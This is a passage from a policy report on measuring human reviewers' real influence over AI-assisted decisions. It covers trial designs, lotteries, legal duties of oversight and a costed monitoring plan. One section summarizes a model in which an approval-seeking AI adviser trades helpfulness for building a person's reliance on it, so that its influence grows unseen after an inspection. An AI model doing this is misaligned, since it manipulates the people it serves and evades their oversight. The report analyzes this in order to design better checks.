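To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design they call a stepped double wedge. They would randomly assign some reviewers to have the tool throughout, some never to have it, some to start using it at different times, and the rest to begin with it and lose it at different times. Hospitals already use ordinary stepped wedge trials, in which units start a treatment one after another, and this design adds a second wedge of staggered stops.

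The table shows a schedule for 100 reviewers over four quarters, with group sizes calculated from Wang and Baiocchi's formula and rounded.

| Group | Reviewers | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 15 | on | on | on | on |
| Never | 18 | off | off | off | off |
| Start in Q2 | 12 | off | on | on | on |
| Start in Q3 | 13 | off | off | on | on |
| Start in Q4 | 15 | off | off | off | on |
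| Stop in Q2 | 8 | on | off | off | off |
| Stop in Q3 | 9 | on | on | off | off |
| Stop in Q4 | 10 | on | on | on | off |

In the third quarter, 25 reviewers have had the tool from the start (15 who always have it and 10 who will lose it in the fourth quarter), and 33 have never had it (18 who never will and 15 who haven't started yet). Thirteen are using it for the first time, and nine have just lost it. These four groups are the four combinations in the formulas. They work in the same months on the same kinds of cases, so a new law or a busy season can't be mistaken for an effect of the tool, as it could in Poland.

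The never-assisted group is the largest because estimates of three of the four effects use people who haven't had the tool. The groups that stop are the smallest because each group's first unaided quarter is used to estimate only one effect, the skilling effect. The formula gives the group sizes that minimize the worst-case total error.

The definitions assume one decision per reviewer in each period. If a period lasts three months, "first use" includes three months of learning, and "just lost it" includes three months in which skill may come back, as Pedersen and colleagues think it does. An office could analyze the first weeks after each change separately, but it would have fewer cases.

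### How many reviewers it takes

The schedule needs at least twice as many reviewers as periods, because one group always has the tool, one never does, and for each period after the first, one group starts using it and another stops. Four quarterly periods need at least 8 reviewers, or 12 with the recommended proportions, since with fewer the smallest group would round down to zero. Twelve monthly periods need at least 24, or 34 with the recommended proportions.

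With one person in a group, though, the office would mostly be measuring that person. Suppose that reviewers' accuracy normally varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that each reviewer decides 250 cases a quarter. With 100 reviewers on the schedule above, the estimates for the third quarter would have roughly these margins:

| Effect | Reviewers compared | Invented value | 95% margin, in points |
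|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 25 and 33 | +4 | ± 2.9 |
| Immediate | 13 and 33 | +6 | ± 3.6 |
| Habituation | 25 and 13 | −2 | ± 3.8 |
| Skilling | 9 and 33 | −6 | ± 4.1 |

The office would probably detect the loss of skill but not the habituation effect. With 25 reviewers, all the margins would double, and the office would be unlikely to detect anything except the immediate effect, and might miss that too.

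A simpler trial, with 50 reviewers who always have the tool and 50 who never do, would measure the global effect to within 2.2 points in every quarter. The double wedge becomes less precise over time, because fewer reviewers have either always had the tool or never had it. In the second quarter, 80 of the 100 reviewers help to estimate the global effect. By the fourth quarter only 33 do, and the margin of error is 3.8 points. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge this loss of precision and recommend the simpler trial when there are few reviewers. But the simpler trial can't show whether reviewers have lost skill, because none of them ever gives up the tool.

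An office can recover some of the precision by recording each reviewer's accuracy before the trial and measuring changes from that baseline. If the differences between reviewers are lasting, 250 earlier cases per reviewer would cut the margin on the skilling effect from 4.1 points to about 2.6.

Reviewers also talk to one another. If those with the tool pass on its usual advice, those without it are exposed to it too. The office may then have to assign whole teams to each schedule, and it would need many more people to get the same precision. The tool must also stay the same throughout, which is difficult when suppliers update their software every few months. Wang and Baiocchi place large language models outside their framework for now, partly because such a model can adapt to the person using it.

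### How often reviewers see the advice

Most offices would find it easier to hide the advice in randomly chosen cases, as Dane County did. But a reviewer who sees advice in half the cases may respond to it differently from one who sees it every time.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe three ways in which the design of a trial could change how responsive a judge is, meaning how likely the judge is to follow a recommendation that differs from the judge's own view:

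- **Exposure.** People like to handle similar cases in similar ways, so a judge who sees a score only occasionally may ignore it. The more often the score appears, the more the judge follows it.
- **Limited capacity.** A judge can act on only so many high-risk warnings. The more of them appear, the less the judge responds to each.
- **Low trust.** A judge who sees the tool make mistakes follows it less, and sees more mistakes when the advice appears more often.

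In the simplest version of the first model, the judge ignores the score unless it has appeared in more than a certain share of past cases. Suppose that share is 60%. A trial that shows the score in half of all cases would then find no effect, and the court might conclude that the tool is harmless or useless. Once the court showed the score in every case, the judge would start to follow it. Under the other two models, the trial would overstate how much the judge would respond after a full rollout.

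These models are based on earlier psychological research, not on measurements of judges at work, and nobody knows which of them fits a given office. An office could find out by randomly assigning reviewers to see advice in 10%, 50% or 90% of their cases. Raji and Liu note that economists use similar designs for job programmes, where helping some people can affect others, but that studies of people working with algorithms rarely use them.

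Wang and Baiocchi calculate how large the error could be if people follow the AI more the longer they use it. Over a long trial, their formula gives

error = −(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b

where p is the share of cases with advice, a is how often the AI is right, and b is how much more often reviewers follow the AI after long, constant use. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and b is 20 percentage points. In this model, following it on another 20 cases in 100 makes 16 decisions right and 4 wrong, a gain of 12 points. Reviewers who see advice in half of all cases develop only half of the habit, so the trial misses 6 of those points. If they see it in 90% of cases, it misses about 1.

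So an office that hides advice in only a small share of cases gets close to the conditions of everyday use and largely avoids this error. It is still exposed to the trap described earlier, because the formula assumes that nobody loses skill.

For estimating the global effect alone, hiding advice case by case may be the better choice. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing over-reliance, where each reviewer makes one decision per period, the double wedge gave a more accurate estimate only with more than about 175 reviewers when the habit was strong, and more than about 3,700 when it was weak. With fewer reviewers, the bias from mixing cases caused less error than the extra noise from comparing people. Few offices have thousands of reviewers doing the same job, so for most, the argument for a double wedge rests on the skilling effect, which case-by-case hiding can't reveal without further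 assumptions.

### Trials that are too short to notice

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which people used the tool more than once. Only 51 (19%) examined whether the tool's effect changed with repeated use or persisted after people lost access to it. Two used a stepped wedge design.

The count is approximate. An AI research tool searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data, which one of the researchers then checked. She changed the tool's answer to this question in 36 cases, in both directions. But the general picture is probably right, and the other figures fit it. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written scenarios, and the median participant made 28 decisions. Someone might learn what a tool's advice looks like in that many decisions, but is unlikely to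 lose a skill that took years to acquire.

### Why the never-assisted group has to come first

Once everyone in an office has used a tool, the office can still measure Y(1,1) and Y(1,0) by showing and hiding the advice. It can no longer measure Y(0,0) or Y(0,1), because both require people who have never used the tool, and hiding the advice for a day doesn't remove a user's past experience with it. Without Y(0,0), the office can't calculate the global effect or the skilling effect.

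Each substitute needs an assumption that may be false. Results from before the rollout, as in Poland, are a fair comparison only if nothing else changed. New recruits may never have seen the tool, but they also lack the experience of the people it has affected, and many will have used other AI systems while training. A neighbouring office without the tool may have different cases and staff. The office could also take the tool away from some people for several months and see whether they improve. Improvement would suggest that they had lost some ability, but it wouldn't show whether they had recovered all of it.

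Setting up the comparison group beforehand takes less work. Few organizations can give everyone a new system on the same day, since they have to install it and train people, so some people have to wait. If the office draws the order at random, those still waiting are a proper comparison group for as long as the rollout lasts, and staggering the starts adds almost no work. The office then has to take two extra steps: keep some reviewers off the tool after the rollout would have ended, and take it away from a few who have used it for some time.

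How long the never-assisted group should last depends on how quickly skill fades, which is largely unknown. The decline in the Polish study, if the tool caused it, appeared within about three months. Slower losses could take years to show, and the group will shrink in the meantime. If 15% of its members leave or change jobs each year, a group of 18 will be down to about 11 after three years. An office can't replace them with people who have already used the tool, so the group should start larger than necessary. The office should also ask members periodically whether they use AI on their own, since METR's experience suggests that some will.

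## Is it fair to leave part of an official decision to chance?

Helen Brown, a family judge in Michigan, had to decide whether two children should spend Christmas Eve with their father or with their grandparents. She urged the two sides to settle, found their arguments equally strong and ordered a coin flip, which the father won. In 2003 the state's supreme court censured her, though she also faced a separate charge. Few people would have objected if a clerk had drawn lots to assign the case to either Brown or a colleague who tended to favor grandparents, even though that draw could also have affected the outcome.

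Samaha, who recounts the case, points out that assigning cases to judges by lottery can have the same effect as deciding them by lottery, because judges differ. He cites a study of immigration judges in New York City whose rates of granting asylum ranged from 5% to 90%. Samaha asks whether courts can defend punishing a judge for openly leaving an outcome to chance when their own random assignment sometimes does the same.

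### Why courts draw lots for judges but not for verdicts

His first argument for lotteries is that they are impartial. When several people have equally good claims to something that can't be divided, such as a seat in a lifeboat, drawing lots treats them equally without wasting it. Good judges are scarce, so litigants can't all have the best one, but a lottery can give each of them the same chance of getting that judge.

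Lotteries also change incentives. Nobody gains by flattering the clerk who would otherwise assign cases, and a prosecutor can't steer a weak case to a friendly judge. Random audits instead give many people a reason to be honest, even though only a few are checked. Lotteries also give judges comparable sets of cases, which makes it possible to see how the judges differ and whether complaints about them are justified.

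These arguments might seem to support Brown's coin too, and Samaha thinks the ideal number of coin flips in court is probably above zero. He still finds the ban understandable. A lottery takes almost no effort to run, so a lazy judge could use it to clear hard cases, and nobody could easily check how hard the judge had tried to decide them first. The ban may also push judges to look longer for a reason. But he concedes that a judge who isn't allowed to admit a tie may pretend to be certain or let prejudice decide the case.

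He doesn't think it helps to say that litigants are owed reasons for the verdict but not for the choice of judge. If that choice can settle the case, it is hard to see why it should need less justification.

Only part of this defence applies to a benefits office. Samaha argues that random assignment respects the mix of outlooks that presidents and senators chose when they appointed the judges. But caseworkers are supposed to apply one policy, not represent different outlooks, and if one refuses twice as many claims as another, the office has a fault to correct. The case for random routing there has to rest mostly on impartiality and on what the office learns.

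Samaha also concedes that lotteries work better when decision-makers differ in outlook than when they differ in ability, because a lottery sends some hard cases to the people least able to handle them. He suggests grouping decision-makers by the kinds of case they can handle and drawing lots within each group. This report defines random routing the same way, and an office should defend this version.

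### Testing rules by lot

Samaha's lotteries produce knowledge as a by-product, but in *Randomizing Law*, Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011) argue that governments should deliberately test statutes and regulations by applying different rules to people, firms or places chosen at random. Most such trials in the United States have tested services for the poor or the treatment of offenders. The three propose extending the practice to fields such as securities law and tax. Once agencies had some experience, they would normally have to publish a "randomization impact statement" to justify adopting a policy, much as they now weigh its costs and benefits. A legislature could also write a law whose content depended on the result of a trial, so that two parties with different predictions would in effect be betting on the outcome.

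Their safeguards are mostly limits on size and time:

- The trial should be as small as it can be while still able to detect an effect, and should start with the policies most likely to work.
- It should last for the shortest period that gives a fair picture of the rule's effects.
- Officials should stop early if one option proves clearly better, or gradually assign more people to the option that is ahead.
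- The unit drawn by lot should be the smallest one that keeps the two groups from affecting each other. Speed limits, for example, should vary by town, because drivers on the same road react to one another.

A permanent programme for measuring human influence fits these limits badly. Abramowicz and colleagues have in mind a trial that ends once it shows which rule is better, whereas an office that hides advice in a few cases every year has no such end point. The best defence of continuing is that suppliers update the software and reviewers get used to it, so last year's result doesn't settle this year's question. That justifies repeating the measurement, but only at a scale the office can defend afresh each time. Samaha comes closer to supporting a permanent programme. He warns that a reform that ends random assignment also removes the means of checking whether the reform worked, though he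 doesn't think this is a reason to keep a lottery for ever.

### Like cases, treated differently

Two people with the same claim should get the same answer, and any lottery seems to break that rule. How serious the breach is depends on what the lottery changes for them.

Random routing changes which reviewer a person gets. Suppose one reviewer in an office would refuse 20% of claims and another would refuse 30% of the same claims. For at least 10 in every 100 claimants, the answer then depends on who reviews the claim. If the office sends surnames from A to M to the first reviewer and the rest to the second, those answers depend on the claimant's surname. Assigning reviewers at random, with equal odds, leaves just as many answers to luck, but every claimant starts with the same 25% risk of refusal, and the office can see the gap between its reviewers.

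The strongest reply to the objection is that ordinary routing already treats like cases differently, and nobody notices. Abramowicz and colleagues make a related point about the death penalty. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), Justice Stewart compared death sentences to lightning strikes, while Justice Marshall observed that they fell on the poor and the ignorant. If Marshall was right, the sentences weren't random, and a true lottery would at least have given everyone an equal chance beforehand.

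The reply doesn't always hold, however, because ordinary routing isn't always arbitrary. The managers in Peru who matched cases to analysts seem to have got more cases finished on time, and a claimant who loses the benefit of such a match has a real complaint. The reply also gets weaker once the lottery has shown that reviewers differ. Until then, the office could say it didn't know. If it keeps assigning claims to the stricter reviewer without training her or checking her refusals, it is knowingly leaving people's claims to luck.

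The reply doesn't help with randomized withholding either. If every reviewer would otherwise have seen the AI's advice, hiding it in some cases creates a difference between them. The number of people affected can still be small. In Dane County, seeing the score led the judge to disagree with it in a net of about 6 fewer cases per 100. If the county had kept hiding the score in one case in ten, a net of about 6 decisions in every 1,000 would have come out differently. The county's trial couldn't show whether those decisions would have been better or worse.

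The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to "checkerboard" statutes, such as a law that made abortion a crime only for women born in even years. Abramowicz and colleagues answer that he was objecting to a compromise, in which a parliament appeals to one principle for half of the women and rejects it for the other half. An experiment applies a single principle, the need to learn a policy's effects, to both groups. That seems right, but only if someone is really trying to learn those effects. An office that hides AI advice at random and never analyses the results has no principle that covers both groups, so Dworkin's objection still applies to it.

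An audit holdout treats people alike most easily, because a recheck done after the decision has taken effect needn't change anything for the applicant. The difficulty comes when the auditor finds a mistake. A wrongly refused applicant in the sample will get the money, and an identical applicant outside it won't. The office can't avoid that without checking every file, but it can search the rest for the same kind of mistake. It should also decide beforehand what to do about mistakes in the applicant's favour. Taking back a payment because a lottery happened to expose it would make the audit a penalty for being drawn, so there is a case for leaving honest mistakes alone. (Checks that delay a payment or demand documents raise a separate problem, discussed with benefit offices above.)

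### Nobody agreed to this

Doctors need a patient's consent before enrolling her in a trial, but defendants and benefit claimants usually give none. Abramowicz and colleagues reply that medicine is special because treatment without consent violates a person's right over her own body. Governments routinely impose rules on people without their individual consent. If a government may apply either of two rules to everybody, they argue, it may apply one of them to some people chosen by lot. Congress accepted this reasoning in 1991, when it authorized a trial that required randomly chosen recipients of unemployment insurance to join a job-search programme.

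They add that a consent requirement favours whatever rule is already in force. Drivers would volunteer for a trial of a higher speed limit, but hardly anyone would volunteer for a lower one, so a government that needed volunteers could only test more lenient rules. Requiring consent would also ruin an audit holdout, because people with something to hide would decline to be checked.

The argument that officials may impose a burden on some people chosen by lot if they may impose it on everybody is weaker than it looks. A rule that burdens everybody also burdens voters who can repeal it, whereas a lottery confined to benefit claimants or people under arrest burdens those with the least power to object. Samaha mentions the same worry about the American income experiments of the 1960s and 1970s, which were run only on poor households. An agency could more easily defend random checks on claimants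 if it also randomly checked large companies' tax returns.

The argument also works only if both options would be lawful and decent for everyone. This is usually true of random routing, since people rarely have a right to a particular official. It is true of withholding AI advice if reviewers can do the job properly without it, as most did until recently. It would not be true if reviewers had lost the skill to work unaided, or if the office had cut the time allowed for each case because reviewers had AI help.

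An office that doesn't ask for consent can still tell people what it is doing. It can publish the share of cases it selects at random, say in each decision letter whether the case was one of them, and reconsider the case on appeal with the hidden advice included. Telling people afterwards avoids one problem in Dane County, where defendants knew about the study beforehand and might have behaved differently because of it.

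### Withholding something known to work

Abramowicz and colleagues use parachutes as an example of something nobody should test in a randomized trial, and they consider the case for an experiment strongest when the evidence doesn't favour either option. One defence of random assignment, already seen in the child-protection trials, is that nobody yet knows whether the thing withheld works. The National Institute of Justice's *Randomized Controlled Trials in Correctional Settings* (2020) adds that some well-meant programmes have left people worse off, and that a lottery is the fairest way to fill scarce places on an untested programme.

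An office that hides AI advice from some reviewers can't justify this by scarcity, because showing the advice to one more reviewer takes almost no extra resources. Its only justification is uncertainty, which is a matter of degree. Abramowicz and colleagues admit that a trial that starts with evenly balanced evidence soon upsets the balance, and that medical trials often continue without telling patients which treatment is ahead. They cite surveys in which patients become less willing to accept random treatment as they learn more about the early results. An office measuring its reviewers will eventually be withholding similar results, and it needs a stopping rule before then, for the reasons seen in the child-protection trials.

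The fairness objection hardly applies to random assignment among reviewers who all seem competent, at least until the results show that one of them isn't. It doesn't apply at all to an audit holdout if the audit adds a check and removes nothing.

The objection overlooks that the AI's advice may be bad, which would harm the people whose reviewers saw it. An office that shows every reviewer the advice from the first day is also experimenting on people, but without a comparison group that could show whether it should stop.

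### Distrust of experiments

People may object to an experiment even if they would accept either of the policies it compares. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital could remind doctors of safety steps by printing them on the doctors' badges, by hanging them on posters, or by assigning patients at random to one or the other to see which works better. People often rated the experiment as less appropriate than imposing either policy on everyone. Education and scientific literacy made no difference. Some participants seemed to think that experts should already know the answer, and some that a policy requires consent when it applies to half of a group but not when it applies to all of it. No single explanation accounted for the whole effect.

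Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) came to a different conclusion about experiments by companies. In *Critical Condition*, they report six studies in which people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked the worse of the policies in it. Whether people appear to dislike the experiment itself depends on what it is compared with. Suppose people rate one policy 4.5 out of 5, the other 3.0 and the experiment 3.2. The experiment scores well below the policies' average of 3.75, but slightly above the worse policy.

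Heck and colleagues (2020) tried to settle the matter by asking the same people to judge two policies and an experiment comparing them. In five preregistered studies with 1,955 participants, many disapproved of the experiment even though they approved of both policies. The debate continued in 2023, when Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis published *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* and other researchers disputed their reading of the data. Aversion to experiments seems to be real in some settings, but nobody can say with confidence how common it is, and the evidence comes from ratings of imagined scenarios.

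An office that plans to hide AI advice in randomly chosen cases could find out what the public objects to by asking about each option separately. If people object to decisions made with the AI, or to decisions made without it, the lottery isn't the main problem. If they accept both and still object to the lottery, their objection doesn't show that the lottery is wrong, because most of them would accept a less informed policy in its place. The office still has reason to explain the scheme early, because its defence will sound better before a scandal. The commission that disciplined a New York judge for tossing a coin over a jail sentence said that "a court of law is not a game of chance". An office facing the same criticism can truthfully reply that its reviewers still decide every case on the evidence in front of them.

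### What the law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as decisions on public benefits, credit and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

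Neither article requires evidence that oversight changes any decisions. A public body must describe its oversight arrangements when it assesses the system's effect on fundamental rights, but it can describe who may override the AI even if nobody ever does. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective unless it sometimes changes a decision, though the Act sets no test for that.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law come with safeguards, such as the right to have a person step in. Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on what the human reviewer does. Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, a token gesture isn't enough,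 and a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the computer's result without actually influencing it. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

A silent run measures actual influence, but the guidelines call only for a record of how people are involved, not a test of whether their involvement matters. The rule even gives organizations a reason to avoid testing. A bank might hide its AI's advice from its loan officers for a month. If the officers reach the same answers anyway, the bank has good evidence of independent judgement. If their decisions differ from a third of the AI's recommendations when the advice is hidden and from almost none when they can see it, the bank has produced evidence against itself. A regulator that wants organizations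 to run the test would have to require it of all of them, or promise some leniency to those that find a problem and fix it.

The U.S. Constitution has no general requirement of human oversight. It matters here mainly as a limit on lotteries, and courts have been fairly tolerant of lotteries outside the courtroom. The leading case is *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), in which New York tried out work requirements for welfare recipients in only some of its districts. The federal appeals court held that equal protection didn't require the state to act everywhere at once or not at all. A state needs only a rational basis for such a trial, and gaining information can be one, provided that the trial doesn't single out a protected group. But the court also temporarily blocked the state from cutting off certain recipients' benefits while they disputed its demands, so people keep their procedural rights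 when they are part of an experiment.

Due process also limits the use of chance. In a 1998 case about clemency, Justice O'Connor wrote for four justices that courts might step in if an official decided by flipping a coin. In all three methods a reviewer decides every case, so none of them does this. Some courts have recommended lotteries to prevent arbitrary use of power. In 1968, for example, a federal appeals court suggested that New York City could choose by lot among equally qualified applicants for public housing, because unchecked official discretion invited abuse.

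American courts haven't made evidence of human influence a general requirement either. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a judge to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but a person who has seen a score can't easily tell what he would have done without it.

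### The reviewers' side

Reviewers have their own reasons to object. A silent run records how they decide without the AI's help, and their employer can use almost any result against them. A manager may conclude that the office doesn't need reviewers who rarely change the AI's recommendations, or accuse those who often change them of ignoring an expensive tool. Reviewers who expect to be judged on their influence can also inflate it by overriding the AI in cases where doing so makes little difference, which would distort the measurement and might hurt applicants.

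The figures for one reviewer are also too uncertain to judge her by. Suppose she decides 250 cases in a quarter, with the AI's advice hidden in 25 of them, and agrees with the AI on about 90% of cases when she sees its advice and 75% when she doesn't. The 95% margin of error on that 15-point gap is about 17 points either way, so the advice might not influence her at all. For 40 such reviewers together, the margin is about 3 points. An office can therefore promise to report influence only for whole teams and lose very little useful information.

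It can't make the same promise about everything it learns. If random routing shows over several years that one reviewer refuses twice as many claims as her colleagues, the claimants' interest in a fair hearing outweighs her interest in privacy. It would be reasonable to take a second look at her files and base any consequences on what is in them, since she may be the one reading the rules correctly.

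France has protected its judges much more strongly. Since 2019, French law has made it a crime to reuse judges' names from published rulings to evaluate, compare or predict how they decide. That spares judges from crude rankings, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether litigants are treated alike. A rule that allowed such research but restricted what employers could do with it would protect reviewers and leave the public better able to check for unequal treatment.

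Random routing can also serve reviewers' interests. Samaha suggests that judges adopted lotteries partly because they regarded one another as equals and didn't trust a chief judge to assign cases. A caseworker who suspects that the manager's friends get the easy files has the same reason to welcome a draw. Other reviewers will lose work they like or are good at. Anyone deciding without the AI will probably need more time, so the office should adjust its targets for those cases.

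Employees in the EU will also have some legal protection. The AI Act treats software as high-risk if it assigns work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates their performance. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. These rules probably don't cover a plain lottery among qualified reviewers, but they may cover a program that scores how well each reviewer suits each case.

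Staff may also object less to experiments they helped to design. Pennsylvania's prison department invited employees at every level to suggest things to test, according to the National Institute of Justice. Employees sent in more than 200 ideas from 2015 onwards, and the department completed at least three dozen randomized trials, on matters such as how often to search prisoners and the colour of the bed sheets. Reviewers know which cases they find hard and where they suspect the AI is wrong, so they could help choose where to hide its advice.

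## A costed plan for a permanent programme

A careful measurement of reviewers' influence can be out of date a year later. The supplier may replace the model, a new law may bring in different cases, or reviewers may come to rely on the advice or tire of it. Stevenson (2018), cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. In the experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), only people who received recommendations shifted their threshold for choosing one answer over the other as the tasks went on.

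Online companies know most about how effects change with time, because the large ones run tens of thousands of experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most agreed that an effect rarely changes direction after a short experiment. In 200 tests at Netflix, the results at two weeks and at two months would have led to the same decision 95% of the time. But the size of an effect often changes. A feature at Pinterest first raised the number of daily users by 7% and later by only 2.5%. The direction can change too. When Facebook removed some quality controls from what a random group of users saw, those users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Office work differs from using an app, but a single trial in an office is probably also better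 evidence of an effect's direction than of its lasting size.

### An adviser whose influence grows

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a mathematical reason not to rely on one check. In his model an AI can only give advice, and a person follows it in a fraction ε of decisions. That fraction changes with use:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. The AI earns more approval from people who rely on it more. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance.

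In Oberman's numerical example, reliance doesn't fade, and each round counts 5% less than the one before. A message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now and, if the person starts with no reliance, raises it by 0.01 in every later round. After discounting, these gains total about 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds and about 0.102 in a session of 16, so only the longer session makes up for the initial loss. If the relationship never ends, his formulas imply that the most rewarding policy builds reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows the AI in about 47% of decisions.

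An inspector who certified on the first day that ε was zero would miss all of this. Checking each message wouldn't help either, because no single message can shift behaviour by more than the current value of ε. Oberman shows that enforcing a limit on ε throughout the relationship restricts how much control the person can lose, and that wiping the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance, though neither measure reverses the effects of decisions already made.

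The model assumes an AI that pursues approval over many rounds, which an ordinary risk score doesn't do. It also leaves out lost skill, so it understates one of the dangers. Even an office that doubts its software is trying to win anyone over can accept the narrower point that influence can grow after an inspection. Measuring that influence every year won't limit it unless someone has decided beforehand what to do about a bad result.

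### Permanent comparison groups that already exist

Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* defines a holdout group as users permanently excluded from a feature or set of features, so that the company can see the combined effect of everything it has released. Statsig, which sells testing software, says in *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* that most teams on Facebook's main app set aside 1–5% of users for six months, then compare results, release those users and draw a new group.

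These groups are useful partly because the company can compare them with other members more than once. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022) describes a LinkedIn programme that withheld a set of changes from 2% of members. In late 2021, comparison with this group showed that the changes had made one measure of gender representation significantly worse. By January, after further changes, most of that effect had faded.

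Long-term holdouts can also be a waste. *SQR* (2018), a guide to experiments at LinkedIn, warns that most end "without any learning" and recommends starting one only with a clear objective. *Validation of massively-parallel adaptive testing using dynamic control matching* (2023) adds that a permanent holdout compares the present system with having none, which is rarely the choice a company faces. Hiding AI advice has the same limitation. To learn whether this year's model is better than last year's, an office would have to assign the two versions at random.

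In medicine, the proposed purpose of withholding advice at random is to keep a risk score accurate. If a score prompts doctors to treat high-risk patients and the treatment works, those patients fall ill less often, and a model retrained on their records will underestimate the risk. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the score for a random group of patients and retraining on them alone. The group should be large enough to train a good model but no larger, because its members go without the score. Under simplified assumptions, the paper proves that the total cost need grow only with the two-thirds power of the population, so the cost for a population eight times as large would be about four times as high. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett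 and colleagues, 2024) describes the practice as not yet standard.

The payment company Stripe similarly adds randomness to its live system to evaluate its fraud model and collect unbiased training data, as Manapat explains in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*.

Several recent proposals come closer to measuring human influence. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) recommends regular rotations in which military and aerospace operators work without algorithms, and counting their unaided performance as a measure of readiness. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want AI developers to plant flawed AI proposals and report how many their staff override. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind on the people who review AI agents' work.

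None of these published programmes or proposals combines random routing, randomized withholding and an audit holdout to track human influence. The plan below is therefore new, though each part has been tried somewhere.

### Hiding the advice in one case in twenty

Suppose an office makes 100,000 AI-assisted decisions a year, each a yes or a no. Its 50 reviewers each handle 2,000 of these cases alongside other duties. Their decisions match the AI's advice 95% of the time when they see it and 80% of the time when they don't, a gap of 15 percentage points.

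If the office hides the advice in 5% of cases, it has 5,000 hidden cases and 95,000 shown ones. The standard error of the gap is

SE = √[0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 5,000 + 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 95,000] = 0.57 points

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 1.1 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first term, because there are so few hidden cases.

A change from one year to the next is harder to detect, since both years' estimates are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the change must be at least

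2.8 × √2 × SE = 2.3 points

A reviewer takes 20 minutes to decide a case without advice and 8 minutes with it, so each case with the advice hidden takes 12 extra minutes. For 5,000 cases, that is 1,000 extra hours. The office normally handles 100,000 cases at 8 minutes each, or about 13,300 hours, so hiding the advice adds 7.5% to the workload.

| Advice hidden in | Margin on the gap | Margin if reviewers differ | Detectable yearly change | Extra hours | Extra work |
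|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of cases | ±2.5 | ±2.8 | 5.0 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 5% | ±1.1 | ±1.8 | 2.3 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 10% | ±0.8 | ±1.6 | 1.6 | 2,000 | 15% |

The third column allows for clustering, meaning that one reviewer's cases resemble each other more than they resemble a colleague's. Some reviewers may follow the advice almost blindly, while others barely look at it. If the true gap has a standard deviation of s points between reviewers, and there are k reviewers, then

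margin = 1.96 × √(SE² + s² ÷ k)

The table uses s = 5 and k = 50. Hiding the advice in more cases shrinks only the first term, so it can't bring the margin below about 1.4 points.

The ±1.1 margin is right for measuring how the advice influenced these 50 people this year, because each of them handled both kinds of case. For reviewers in general, including those it will hire next year, the office should use ±1.8. Staff turnover also makes changes harder to detect. Replacing all 50 reviewers with new people would raise the smallest detectable change from 2.3 to 3.6 points.

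Withholding the advice from particular reviewers, rather than on particular cases, would be much less precise. If five reviewers worked without it for half a year each, the office would again have 5,000 hidden cases. But with only five reviewers, whose unaided agreement would vary by the same 5 points, the margin would be at least ±4.5 points.

The precision depends far more on the number of cases in which the advice is hidden than on their share of all cases. To get a margin of ±2.5, a small office with 5,000 decisions a year would have to hide the advice in about a fifth of them or combine several years of results.

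### What the overrides are worth

The gap measures influence. To measure contribution, the office draws 500 of the year's roughly 5,000 overrides at random and gives the files to auditors, who see neither the AI's advice nor the reviewer's decision. Suppose they reach the reviewer's answer in 60% of the files and the AI's in the other 40%. Compared with following the AI every time, the reviewers have then improved accuracy by

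human contribution = 5% × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1.0 point

with a margin of ±0.4. The 5% is the share of shown cases in which reviewers override the AI. Over 100,000 cases, 1.0 point is about 1,000 more correct decisions a year.

Clustering matters here too, because the quality of overrides can vary a lot between reviewers, as it did among the bail judges. If the share of correct overrides has a standard deviation of 15 points between reviewers, the margin grows to about ±0.6.

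Auditors also make mistakes. If they pick the wrong answer in a random 10% of files, the true share of correct overrides is 62.5% and the contribution is 1.25 points. Mistakes that auditors share with reviewers are worse, because they make the contribution look larger than it is. The office could borrow some auditors from another region to reduce this problem.

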